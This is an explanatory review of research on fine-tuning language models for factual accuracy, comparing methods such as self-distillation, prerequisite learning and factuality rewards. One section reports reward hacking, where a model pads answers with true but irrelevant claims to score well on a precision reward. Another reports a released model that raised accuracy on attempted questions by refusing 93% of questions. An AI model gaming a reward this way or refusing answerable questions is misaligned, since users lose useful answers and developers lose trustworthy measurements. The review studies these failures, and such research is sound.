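For example, the training data places the invented town of Bergadena in Greece. The teacher, which was never trained on the name, might give Italy 50%, Spain 30% and Greece 20%. Ordinary SFT keeps raising the probability of Greece until it is close to 100%. With the penalty, the loss on this one word is lowest when Greece has about 63%, Italy 26% and Spain 11%. The model has learned the fact, because Greece is now its top answer, but training has lowered the probability of Italy by less. If learning about one place disturbs the stored facts about places with similar names, as the overlap experiments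 suggest, this smaller change should do less damage to the stored facts about Milan.

Held-out accuracy ended at 91%, about 2 points below its peak, whereas ordinary SFT lost about 15 points. The model still learned 93% of the new facts, compared with 95% for ordinary SFT. The benefit was even greater for facts that the small model had recalled less reliably, with accuracy ending at about 58% instead of 43%. The two larger models ended at about 95% on held-out facts, compared with about 85% for ordinary SFT.

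The penalty appears to reduce forgetting by preserving the plausible wrong answers. In another experiment with 10,000 invented places, Kaplan and colleagues applied it only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position, out of a vocabulary about 2,000 times as large. Forgetting still fell from about 10 points to 3. When they chose 76 tokens at random, it stayed at about 10.

The results also depend on when the teacher is saved. A teacher saved before any fine-tuning slowed the learning of new facts and gave the least protection to old ones, perhaps because it hadn't learned the question format. Among teachers saved after the first epoch, later ones gave less protection.

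Other researchers use the name "self-distillation" for methods whose teacher sees the expert answer in its prompt. Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, compared 20 versions in 1,200 training runs on tasks such as chemistry questions and arithmetic in base nine. Ordinary SFT produced the largest gains on most tasks, but at the accuracy the other versions reached, it had lost more general ability than most of them. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained four models to match such a teacher on the expert's answers. Average accuracy on new tasks was 0.6 to 1.8 points higher than with SFT. After training on tool use, the models also kept more general ability, by less than a point. These methods mainly help a model learn a skill, so their results are weak evidence of how well the method of Kaplan and colleagues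 protects facts.

### Limiting changes to the weights

It might seem simpler to stop the weights from moving far. Kaplan and colleagues tried several ways of doing this on the same data, and report the best setting for each:

| Method | Held-out known facts | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay (shrinks all weights) | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Penalty on distance from the saved copy's weights | 80.9% | 94.9% |
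| Elastic weight consolidation (protects the weights that matter most for known facts) | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA (trains small add-on matrices) | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

None of the weight-based methods recovered more than about 5 of the 15 points lost. A stronger version of elastic weight consolidation raised held-out accuracy to 87%, but the model then learned only 44% of the new facts. These methods probably fall short because weight changes of the same size can have very different effects on a model's answers, and a general limit on weights doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Self-distillation instead penalizes changes in the predictions directly.

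Adjusting the size of each training step may work better. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the damage a step can do is limited by the learning rate times the square root of the current loss. Their method, FINCH, divides the learning rate by the square root of a running average of the loss, so the learning rate halves when that average quadruples.

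One test of FINCH used questions about 200 invented authors. With Qwen3 4B, FINCH scored 83.3% on the new material and ordinary SFT scored 83.5%. The average on four general benchmarks rose by 0.1 points with FINCH but fell by 9.6 with SFT. A penalty on weight changes and LoRA again helped only partly, with drops of 5.4 and 7.4 points. With Llama 3 8B, FINCH reduced the average drop from 9.0 points to 1.2. But these benchmarks cover reasoning and instruction-following as well as knowledge, so we can't tell from them whether FINCH protects individual facts as well as self-distillation does.

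### Forgotten facts that come back

A model can still store some facts that it seems to have forgotten. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies and then fine-tuned it on new people. The answers about the new people overlapped with those in only one of the original sets. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered as training continued on the new people alone, and then declined slowly.

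They attribute the collapse to a shared shift early in training, when the model's internal representations of the old subjects all move in a direction that favors the new answers. The model keeps the differences between subjects that it needs to tell the old facts apart. Subtracting the shared shift eliminated the collapse in this transformer, and removing one direction from each weight update restored old facts in a pretrained language model.

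Developers can't count on more training to bring facts back, though. In the pretrained model, recall recovered on its own only when the new names gave no clue to the answers, and the slow decline affected the individual facts.

### The test on ordinary instructions

Kaplan and colleagues also tried both remedies in the Alpaca test, without sorting the examples into known and unknown facts. They used another model to judge the answers to 200 instructions.

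| Training | Judged preference after 4 epochs | Known facts, before → after 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 82.1% → 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 82.1% → 85.2% |
| Attention only | 47.2% | 81.7% → 86.0% |

The judge had preferred the original model's answers about 39% of the time, so all three procedures improved the model's answers. Repeated evaluations of the original model varied by a point or two, so self-distillation's small lead over SFT could be due to chance. Attention-only training may have made the answers slightly worse.

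Self-distillation got about 13 more of the 229 factual questions right than ordinary SFT. Stopping ordinary SFT early would have closed this gap, because its factual accuracy after three epochs was higher than either remedy's final score. But its judged quality peaked an epoch later, and a developer without factual test questions might not know when to stop. The stopping point matters less with either remedy.

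### Reducing confidence in risky facts

PRISM, the method of Xu and colleagues, changes the training signal only on words that state facts. A preparatory step splits each training answer into atomic claims and gives every sentence a risk score from 0 (well supported) to 1. If a sentence relies on a riskier one earlier in the answer, it takes on that sentence's score. Training then uses the loss

L = L_SFT + λ × average over fact-bearing tokens of α × (−log(1 − p))

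Here p is the probability the model gives to the token in the training answer. The term −log(1 − p) grows rapidly as p approaches 1, so it discourages near-certainty. The weight α equals the risk score if the training token is already the model's top choice and would still be after its probability was cut in proportion to the risk. Otherwise, α is zero.

Suppose the model gives the training token a probability of 80% and the next most likely token 10%, and the risk score is 0.5. The cut would halve the training token's probability to 40% and triple the other's to 30%, which leaves the training token ahead, so PRISM applies the penalty. If the second token had started at 15%, it would have risen to 45% and overtaken the training token, so PRISM would not apply the penalty.

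PRISM therefore limits how confident a model becomes in a risky fact but doesn't prevent the model from learning it, because the penalty begins only when the model already prefers that fact. At the recommended λ of 0.1, a token with a risk of 0.5 would settle at a probability of about 87% if a third of the tokens carried facts. A true but unfamiliar claim could also escape the penalty, because the risk score measures how well supported a claim is, not whether the base model knows it.

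Xu and colleagues report that three models trained with the penalty scored 0.5 to 2.8 points higher on average across three factual tests than with ordinary SFT, with no loss in average general ability. The evidence that the penalty caused the gain is weak. When they tried four values of λ on Qwen3 4B, two gave slightly better factual scores than ordinary SFT and two gave slightly worse ones, with no clear trend. Two of the three tests also supply five retrieved passages with each question, and the third checks whether an answer agrees with a given source, so none of them tests long answers written from memory, which are the main concern with elaborate data.

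### Teaching the facts before the style

Prerequisite learning tries to remove the reason for guessing. If the model already has the facts when it learns to write the answers, those answers can't teach it to state things it doesn't know. Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, do this with two LoRA add-ons:

1. Turn the training answers into separate statements, paraphrase each one several times, and train a knowledge add-on to learn them.
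2. Freeze the knowledge add-on, and train a skill add-on to write the full answers while the first is in place.
3. Remove the knowledge add-on, so that the finished model has the new skill and its original knowledge.

For long answers, the researchers invented people and made several knowledge add-ons for each. One might contain only Avery Linwood's birth year, and another only her birthplace. They changed the target biography to match, so the skill add-on had to learn to use whatever facts were available. They then tested Llama 3 8B on biographies of 183 real people. The last two columns are products of published averages, so they are approximate.

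| Training | Support rate | Claims per biography | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT on real biographies | 32.7% | 20.8 | 6.8 | 14.0 |
| SFT on subjects the model knows | 41.2% | 15.4 | 6.3 | 9.1 |
| SFT on the invented biographies | 15.4% | 20.6 | 3.2 | 17.4 |
| Prerequisite learning on the invented biographies | 45.3% | 16.0 | 7.2 | 8.8 |

The last two rows used the same invented biographies, so the large difference between them comes from teaching the facts first. Models trained with prerequisite learning also made fewer false claims than models trained with ordinary SFT, and no fewer true ones. Shorter answers don't fully explain this, since prerequisite learning remained the most accurate method when Liu and colleagues varied the length of the training biographies. In answers about medical subjects, the support rate rose from 69.9% to 74.4% with almost the same number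 of claims.

This is the best evidence here that a training procedure can reduce overreach in long answers. But the training biographies were synthetic, so the result doesn't show that it would work on a specialist's answers about real subjects. The finished model also loses the new facts, answering 4% of questions about them correctly, compared with 58% for a model fine-tuned on them directly. A developer could leave the knowledge add-on in place. In a test with new invented subjects, the model with the add-on answered about 95% of short questions correctly, but the researchers didn't test whether keeping it would damage older knowledge.

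### When new facts make a model terse

Fine-tuning on facts can also damage behavior that has nothing to do with those facts. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) trained three small instruction-following models on 9,600 short questions and answers from either engineering documents or recent biomedical articles. Scores fell by an average of 35 points on four benchmarks that required a written answer, but by less than half a point on MMLU, where the researchers only compared the probabilities the models assigned to the answer options.

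The models had become terse after training on answers that averaged about 30 tokens. The typical reply to an instruction-following prompt shrank from 190 words to 20, and solutions to mathematics problems went from 242 words to 42. One model, asked to write a letter in lowercase urging a friend to vote, wrote a single sentence that began with a capital.

InstructReplay prevents most of this decline. It saves the original model's answers to 9,600 general instructions before training. Each training step then combines the ordinary loss on new facts with a KL penalty that keeps the model's predictions on those answers close to the original model's. The average decline over all five benchmarks fell from 28.1 points to 2.4, and the models learned the new facts about as well as with ordinary SFT.

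The penalty's effect depended on the text it was applied to. When Shi and colleagues applied it to the new factual answers instead, the average decline was still 20.6 points. Self-distillation also applies its penalty to the training answers, so it may protect related facts without protecting unrelated abilities. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because they used different teachers and penalty weights. The source of the replayed answers also mattered. When the researchers trained on both kinds in the same way, the decline was 3.1 points with the model's own answers and 7.5 with answers from the instruction dataset.

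Training on long expert answers could make a model's replies too long rather than too short. In these experiments, failures were also more common when a reply was much longer than the original model's. Replay could keep the model from answering simple questions with a page of detail, but it might also weaken a style change the developer wants. Replay requires a model that already answers well, so a developer starting from a base model would have nothing suitable to replay. All three models tested had only about 4 billion parameters, and training lasted 300 steps.

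### Choosing a procedure

Attention-only training is the simplest option for a developer who wants only the style of the expert answers. Prerequisite learning takes more work, but its results on long answers have been more convincing. Both methods largely discard the new facts in the expert answers.

Self-distillation suits a developer who wants the model to learn new facts and keep its existing knowledge. If the starting model already follows instructions, it also makes sense to replay its own answers during training, although none of these studies tested the combination. The developer should also check that the model has learned the new facts, because Kaplan and colleagues trained for up to 50 epochs in their main experiment, and a typical run of a few epochs may teach only a small share of them.

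Neither attention-only training nor self-distillation has been shown to stop overreach in long answers. Kaplan and colleagues measured only the loss of known facts. Their attention-only model kept its old knowledge but got just 1% of the new facts right, and since no training example showed it how to decline, it presumably guessed wrong on nearly all the rest. In the Alpaca test, the factual questions were short, and the judge rated the quality of answers without checking each claim.

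Becker and colleagues regard these remedies as separate from editing the training answers, so a developer could both remove unfamiliar claims and use self-distillation. Their tests of long answers cover only the edited data, so it is unknown whether adding self-distillation would make those answers more accurate.

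## Does rewarding accuracy preserve detail?

Several research groups report that rewarding a model for accurate answers makes it more accurate without making it less detailed. But when Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five such methods in October 2026, none substantially improved on its starting model. Their training runs were small, so the methods may still work at full scale.

### Learning from scores

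Developers usually follow supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with a stage in which the model writes its own answers and a judge or a program scores them. At this stage the model no longer has to imitate expert answers that contain facts unfamiliar to it.

Preference optimization uses answers that the developer collects and scores in advance. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each training example has a better answer y_c and a worse one y_r, and training minimizes

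L = −log σ( β × [ log(π(y_c)/π_ref(y_c)) − log(π(y_r)/π_ref(y_r)) ] )

Here π is the probability the model now gives to an answer, π_ref is the probability it gave before this stage, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The setting β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the worse answer to the better one.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training. A common version, GRPO, has it write several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If four answers earn 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, the average is 0.6. Training then makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely.

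A reward for precision alone favors short answers. Suppose a model could make ten claims about a person, and the safest has a 99% chance of being right, while the average across all ten is 80%. Its expected precision would be 0.80 if it made all ten claims and 0.99 if it made only the safest.

All-or-nothing rewards are harsher, especially on long answers. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) tests one that gives an answer 0 if any sentence is unsupported or contradictory, and 1 otherwise. If each sentence had an independent 95% chance of passing, a 10-sentence answer would earn the reward 60% of the time and a 50-sentence answer only 8% of the time.

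Rewarding coverage alone has the opposite problem. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) started with a reward that gives points for each item on a checklist, then added a term requiring every part of an answer to be necessary and correct. The answers became shorter but covered about as much of the checklist. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, their win rate against the starting model's answers was 74.1%, compared with 22.1% for the checklist reward alone.

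### A reward with three parts

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tried to close these loopholes with the reward

R = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B

- F is the number of supported claims and T is the number of all claims, as counted by a faster version of VeriScore.
- The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator so that an answer with no claims doesn't require division by zero.
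- The second term rewards detail. The logarithm makes each extra supported claim worth less than the one before.
- B is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise.
- λ and μ set the weights of detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead.

The third term discourages irrelevant content. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law, which raised both its precision and its count of supported claims.

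Consider two answers that are both 80% accurate, leaving out the relevance bonus:

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claims (T) | 5 | 50 |
| Supported claims (F) | 4 | 40 |
| F/(T + 1) | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Reward with λ = 0 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Reward with λ = 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Reward with λ = 0.1 | 0.83 | 1.16 |

The long answer scores higher even when λ is zero, because of the 1 in the denominator. This effect is largest for very short answers. One correct claim scores 0.50, while ten score 0.91 and fifty score 0.98. *Only Say What You Know* describes the detail and relevance terms as a way to avoid overly short answers, but the main published model uses λ = 0, which leaves only the first and third terms.

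The weights also determine how much the reward encourages guessing. With λ at 0, adding a claim to the long answer raises the expected reward if the claim has more than a 78% chance of being supported. With λ at 0.1, the threshold falls to about 70%.

### The published gains

Chen and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which already follows instructions. They first fine-tuned it to reason before answering, using the most accurate of ten sampled answers to each of 3,000 prompts. They then trained it with GRPO on about 4,000 more prompts. The table gives averages over six long-answer benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred a model's answer over the starting model's.

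| Training | Support rate | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

SFT alone made answers more accurate but less detailed. GRPO more than recovered the lost detail, and the final model made about half as many unsupported claims as the starting model (10.8 per answer against 22.1). DPO was almost as accurate, but GPT-4o rated its answers much lower, even though the researchers had tried to prevent shortening. Because the more accurate of two answers is often the shorter, they had used only pairs whose lengths differed by 10% or less.

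They also trained models with different parts of the reward:

| Reward | Support rate | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision term only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The precision term alone did not make the answers less detailed, perhaps because its denominator penalizes very short ones, but it did make them less relevant. The second row has the best support rate and more supported claims than all but one of the others, but the lowest win rate when GPT-4o judged the answers. Chen and colleagues found that this model had added general statements that were true but largely irrelevant to the question. A developer who tracked only accuracy and the number of supported claims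 would have chosen this model.

The gains are large, but they were measured by automatic scoring, with no human evaluation. The researchers used a version of VeriScore for the reward and the original VeriScore for the final test.

### FactAlign, KnowRL and FAITH

In *FactAlign*, Huang and Chen (2024) label single answers as good or bad instead of comparing pairs. An answer is good if its F1@100 is above 0.75, which requires both accuracy and many claims. They also label each sentence, counting it as good only if evidence supports every claim in it. They repeat the process three times with fresh answers from the model.

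With Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, F1@100 rose from 61.7 to 86.5, but the support rate rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. Most of the gain came from length, since the number of claims per answer doubled from 67 to 135. By these averages, the model made about 56 more supported claims per answer and 12 more unsupported ones. Llama 3 8B did better, making about 17 more supported claims and 6 fewer unsupported ones.

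In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) train reasoning models on short questions. A correct answer scores 2 points, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1. The model also gains or loses 1 point for format, and gains up to 1 more depending on the share of claims in its reasoning that evidence supports.

Ignoring the reasoning term, if a model has probability p of being right, its expected reward for answering is 3p − 1, so refusing gives a higher reward whenever p is below two thirds. On 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, a 7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, and its refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. The share of correct answers stayed at 1.7%, or five questions, so the drop in wrong answers came entirely from refusing more often.

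In *FAITH*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in each prompt how well the model seems able to answer the question. They base this description on six sampled answers, checking whether any is correct and whether all six mean the same thing. They then fine-tune the model, apply reinforcement learning, and use a second model with retrieved documents to correct the answers.

With Llama 3 8B, accuracy on questions the model was thought to know averaged 61.5% after ordinary SFT and 74.3% with the full method. But SFT with the extra words in the prompt reached 72.3%, so reinforcement learning and retrieval together added only 2 points. The reward has a term for the state of the model's knowledge, but that term depends only on the question, so it doesn't favor a refusal over a wrong answer.

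### Attempts to reproduce the results

Amatya and colleagues tested these four methods and FLAME, which uses the model's own answers as training data and then applies DPO. They call Chen and colleagues' method FactGRPO. They first tried to repeat each method in its original setup, as far as the released code and data allowed:

| Method and measure | Published change | Reproduced change |
|---|---|---|
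| FLAME, support rate on biographies | +5.6 points | +2.6 points |
| FactAlign, F1@100 after retraining | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
| FactGRPO, support rate on biographies | +21.2 points | +1.1 points |
| FactGRPO, supported claims per biography | +4.5 | −1.2 |
| FAITH, accuracy gained from reinforcement learning | +1.2 points | +0.3 points |

When FLAME was reproduced, its gain in accuracy partly held up, but its helpfulness did not. The published model won 51.2% of comparisons with a conventionally trained one, while the reproduced model won 37.7%. The reproduction had to use substitutes for FLAME's code and reward models, which had not been released, and for the original judge, which was no longer available. These substitutes may account for some of the gap.

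Amatya and colleagues retrained FactAlign without the general instruction data that Huang and Chen had mixed in, and saw no gain. The original experiment without that data had also produced no gain. On 190 prompts, however, the released model made more supported claims per answer than its starting model (32.4 compared with 30.5) and fewer unsupported ones (12.0 compared with 14.7). This modest improvement is the clearest sign in the reproduction that training for accuracy can preserve detail.

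The released KnowRL model shows how misleading accuracy on attempted questions can be. On 500 SimpleQA questions, this measure rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, a little more than the published gain. But refusals rose from 10% to 93%, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. In the team's own training runs, the released learning rate also led the model to refuse almost everything. The paper's settings avoided this when the team included the paper's initial SFT stage.

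### One model, five methods

The researchers then applied all five methods to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and scored the results the same way. The first three columns of figures cover 490 biographies. Support rates are averages over biographies, so they don't equal supported claims divided by all claims.

| Model | Claims | Supported claims | Support rate | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 41.6% |
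| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 17.0% |

No method produced more supported claims than the starting model. Only FAITH had a higher support rate, and its biographies averaged three words. Dong and colleagues had designed FAITH for questions with short answers and tested it on them, and SFT on those answers was enough to shorten the biographies from 274 words to three.

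FactGRPO made the model decline far fewer questions on SimpleQA. This raised the share it answered correctly from 3.4% to 5.2%, but it also raised the share it answered incorrectly from about 15% to 53%.

### Satisfying the reward without being useful

The precision term in FactGRPO's reward credits true statements even when they are irrelevant to the question. A version trained without the relevance term, when asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, replied that it might not have any information on him, then described what garden designers do and named a few famous ones. The precision term gave this answer 0.93 out of 1.

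A plain admission of ignorance contains no claims, so it would score zero on the same term. The relevance term adds only 0.1 for an answer that the judge prefers. A model that doesn't know the subject therefore gains far more by writing about something else than by admitting ignorance and stopping.

The reward clearly leaves room for padding answers with true but irrelevant claims, but these short training runs may not have taught the model to do so more often. Amatya and colleagues found such claims in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, and the range across methods that answered at length was 36% to 46%. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the number of supported claims per biography by 1.1 for FactGRPO and 1.4 for the starting model. On more general questions, the drop was slightly larger for FactGRPO than for the starting model.

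The other rewards had different weaknesses. KnowRL's reward needs a reference answer and a particular format, so most of the reward stopped working on open-ended prompts. FAITH's reward model can accept an incomplete answer if the reference answer contains it. When the researchers scored the models' answers with each method's reward, FLAME's reward gave the starting model higher scores than the model trained with FLAME. FactGRPO's reward gave its own model higher scores only because the other models failed its format check.

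### How much weight can the failures bear?

These results come from one 8-billion-parameter model, trained once per method using small add-on matrices instead of full fine-tuning. FactGRPO ran for 400 training steps, about 11% of the published amount, and its average reward rose only from 0.70 to 0.72. This run therefore provides little evidence about what the reward does when training succeeds.

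The short reinforcement learning run doesn't explain everything, because the results already differed after SFT, which comes before it. In the original study, SFT alone raised the support rate on biographies from 25.9% to 36.5%. With the same released SFT data, Amatya and colleagues measured 35.1% before and 35.3% after. Differences in scoring could explain this, since the starting model scored 9 points higher in the new study.

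Across the methods, the stage after SFT changed long-answer support rates and F1@K by less than 3 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. This fits the researchers' view that SFT had already fixed the length and format of the answers, but also the simpler explanation that they didn't train the models for long enough.

### Scores that move more than the models

The scoring has problems of its own, which affect the original studies as well as the reproduction. Amatya and colleagues changed one part of it at a time:

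- **Relevance.** Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered support rates by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on general fact-seeking instructions, for every method that answered at length.
- **Evidence.** Checking biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of a web search lowered support rates by about 20 points. The starting model's fell from 35% to 14%, and FLAME and FactGRPO moved from below it to above it.
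- **Judge.** Replacing GPT-4o with an open model changed up to a third of the grades on TruthfulQA, although FactGRPO and FAITH still did much worse than the others.
- **Target length.** With all models scored on the same answers, F1@K for the starting model's biographies was 0.44 with K at 5 and 0.33 with K at 29.

Apart from FAITH's three-word answers, the only significant gain on long answers was in FactGRPO's F1@20 on biographies after relevance filtering, which rose from 0.325 to 0.342. This gain was no longer significant when K was 23 instead of 20. Claim extraction was also unreliable, since two scoring runs on the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half the time.

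Two of the researchers also checked 300 claims by hand without seeing the automatic labels. Both judged that 24 were not claims. They agreed with each other 78% of the time on whether web evidence supported a claim, and where they agreed, VeriScore matched them on 84% of claims. Elsewhere, VeriScore had counted bare song titles as supported claims and had counted "community leader" twice for the same person.

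VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If those rates applied to the starting model's biographies, the true number of supported claims would be about 17 out of 27.6, instead of 12. This is a rough estimate, because the sample wasn't representative and the rates exclude claims the two people disagreed on.

Such mistakes matter even more in training, because a reward based on this kind of checker would penalize many claims that the evidence supports. Specialist details may be especially likely to be penalized if they rarely appear explicitly in search results. The relevance filter was also too strict, since the two people agreed with only 55% of its removals. The true effect of padding is therefore probably smaller than the drops above suggest.

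### Later training in OLMo 3

Becker and colleagues tested full-scale training by comparing public checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, an open model. Its developers released one checkpoint after SFT, one after DPO, and one after reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify, as in mathematics. The counts of unsupported claims below are approximate because they are calculated from the published support rates.

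| Latest stage | Refusals, biographies | Supported claims, biographies | Unsupported claims, biographies | Support rate, biographies | Supported claims, WildHalu | Support rate, WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 of 500 | 4,638 | 10,470 | 30.7% | 6,939 | 77.9% |
| DPO | 200 of 500 | 5,230 | 6,210 | 45.7% | 7,566 | 76.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 229 of 500 | 4,860 | 4,520 | 51.8% | 7,235 | 78.5% |

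On biographies, DPO increased both accuracy and the total amount of correct detail. Refusals probably explain much of the higher support rate, but they can't explain the extra supported claims, because a refusal contains none. The model made about 17 supported claims per biography it wrote after DPO, compared with 9 after SFT. Some of that difference comes from refusing to write about obscure people, but the total number of supported claims still rose by about 600 even though the model wrote 191 fewer biographies.

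The trade-off on WildHalu is more ordinary. DPO added about 630 supported claims and 340 unsupported ones, and reinforcement learning then removed about 330 of each. The support rate ended less than one percentage point higher than it started.

Because these are finished checkpoints, nobody can separate the effect of rewarding factual accuracy from that of the rest of the later training. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, averaged a support rate of 44.7% on their six benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek V3. R1 also made fewer supported claims. They suspect that its training focused on mathematics and code and neglected factual accuracy.

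Editing the SFT data was competitive with these later stages on one of the two benchmarks. Becker and colleagues fine-tuned the OLMo 3 base model on answers edited with Recall Rewrite, which removes claims the base model can't consistently recall. The resulting model had a support rate of 82.7% on WildHalu, higher than any official checkpoint's. On biographies, the final official model had a higher support rate than this model and about 1,100 more supported claims. The researchers didn't test whether applying the later stages to this model would combine the two gains.

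## How should a developer weigh detail against accuracy?

A developer should first decide whether the model needs the facts in the expert answers or only their style, then estimate how much harm a false claim does compared with the good a true one does. That ratio, together with published support rates and claim counts, is enough for a rough comparison of training methods.

### Style or facts

Suppose a hospital has 2,000 answers that its pharmacists wrote to patients' questions. If it wants a model to copy their tone, structure and plain wording, the facts in the answers are incidental, and it loses little by deleting the ones the base model doesn't know. If it wants the model to know what the pharmacists know, it needs those facts, but supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a poor way to teach them.

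OpenAI's guidance for developers makes a similar distinction. *Optimizing LLM Accuracy* recommends retrieval, in which a search step adds relevant documents to the prompt, when the model's knowledge is missing or out of date, or when the task depends on private information. It recommends fine-tuning when the format, tone or reasoning is wrong or inconsistent. A second guide, *Model optimization*, lists four uses for supervised fine-tuning, none of which is adding facts: classification, nuanced translation, producing a specific format, and correcting failures to follow instructions.

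The first guide includes a test of GPT-4 on correcting errors in Icelandic sentences, a task for which the model already had the knowledge it needed. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with the right correction, was 62 with instructions alone, 70 with three examples in the prompt, and 87 after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. Adding retrieved examples to the fine-tuned model lowered its score by four points. This is one old test of one task, but it shows that retrieval can make results worse when the model already has the knowledge it needs.

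### When the model needs new facts

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, compared retrieval with continued pre-training, which trains the model further on plain text. To test new facts, they had GPT-4 write 910 multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia articles about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the models' training data ended. They also tried continued pre-training with ten paraphrases of each passage. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score 25%:

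| Model | No new text | Retrieval | Continued pre-training | The same, with paraphrases | Paraphrases and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 87.5 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3 | 58.5 | 21.9 | 39.2 | 52.0 |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6 | 87.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 | 82.6 |

Retrieval alone was much more accurate than continued pre-training, and also more accurate than the two combined. Accuracy rose with the number of paraphrases, so the models needed training on many versions of a fact. But a set of expert answers may well state each specialist fact only once.

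Retrieval had an advantage in this test because the searchable collection contained the passage each question was based on. On five exam subjects without that advantage, retrieval beat continued pre-training in 28 of 30 comparisons, but by only about 5 percentage points on average. Even that slightly overstates the benefit, because the figures use whichever number of retrieved passages worked best in each test. The researchers didn't test SFT because earlier work suggested that it doesn't reliably teach new knowledge. They also tested only small 2023 models on multiple-choice questions, so the result provides little evidence about long answers.

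Continued pre-training may be more worthwhile with a large body of specialist text, as in the legal comparison by El Hamdani and colleagues. Some teams combine it with retrieval. *Large Language Models for Social Networks* (2024) describes adding retrieval after training a model on domain text, partly because the model's knowledge is frozen after its last update. A practitioner's article, *When to fine tune and when not to*, calls retrieval much simpler for knowledge outside the training data. It recommends fine-tuning for bringing a small, cheap model up to a larger one's standard on a narrow task.

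Retrieval can also fail. The search may return the wrong document, and *FineTuneBench* (2024), a test of commercial fine-tuning services, notes that models don't reliably follow retrieved text that conflicts with what they learned in pre-training.

A developer who plans to use retrieval can still train on elaborate answers by putting the source documents in the training prompts. This trains the model to take details from the documents rather than from memory. OpenAI advises including retrieved text in the fine-tuning examples for any application that will use retrieval. LFRQA would suit this approach, since most of its answers came from annotators who had the documents in front of them.

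Keeping facts in documents also makes it easier to change models. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning service to new customers in May 2026, and the remaining active customers can start training jobs only until January 6, 2027. Fine-tuned models stop working when OpenAI retires their base models, which will happen on January 14, 2027, for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. A developer could then use the same documents with another model, but would lose any facts stored only in the fine-tuned model's weights. Other fine-tuning services remain. For example, Google Cloud's documentation describes supervised tuning for its Gemini models.

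### How likely must a claim be?

Let v be the value of a true claim, L the loss from a false one, and p the chance that a particular claim is true. Including the claim is worth p × v − (1 − p) × L on average, which is positive when

p > L / (v + L)

If v is 1 and L is 4, the threshold is 0.8. Only the ratio of L to v matters, so v is 1 from here on.

Suppose a model could make five claims about an obscure chemist, with these invented probabilities:

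| Claim | Chance of being true | Average worth if L = 1 | Average worth if L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profession | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Nationality | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Birth year | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| University | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| Doctoral adviser | 0.40 | −0.20 | −2.00 |

When L is 4, the best answer includes the first three claims and is worth 1.95. An answer with all five would be worth −0.55, which is worse for the reader than no answer. When L is 1, the university is also worth including.

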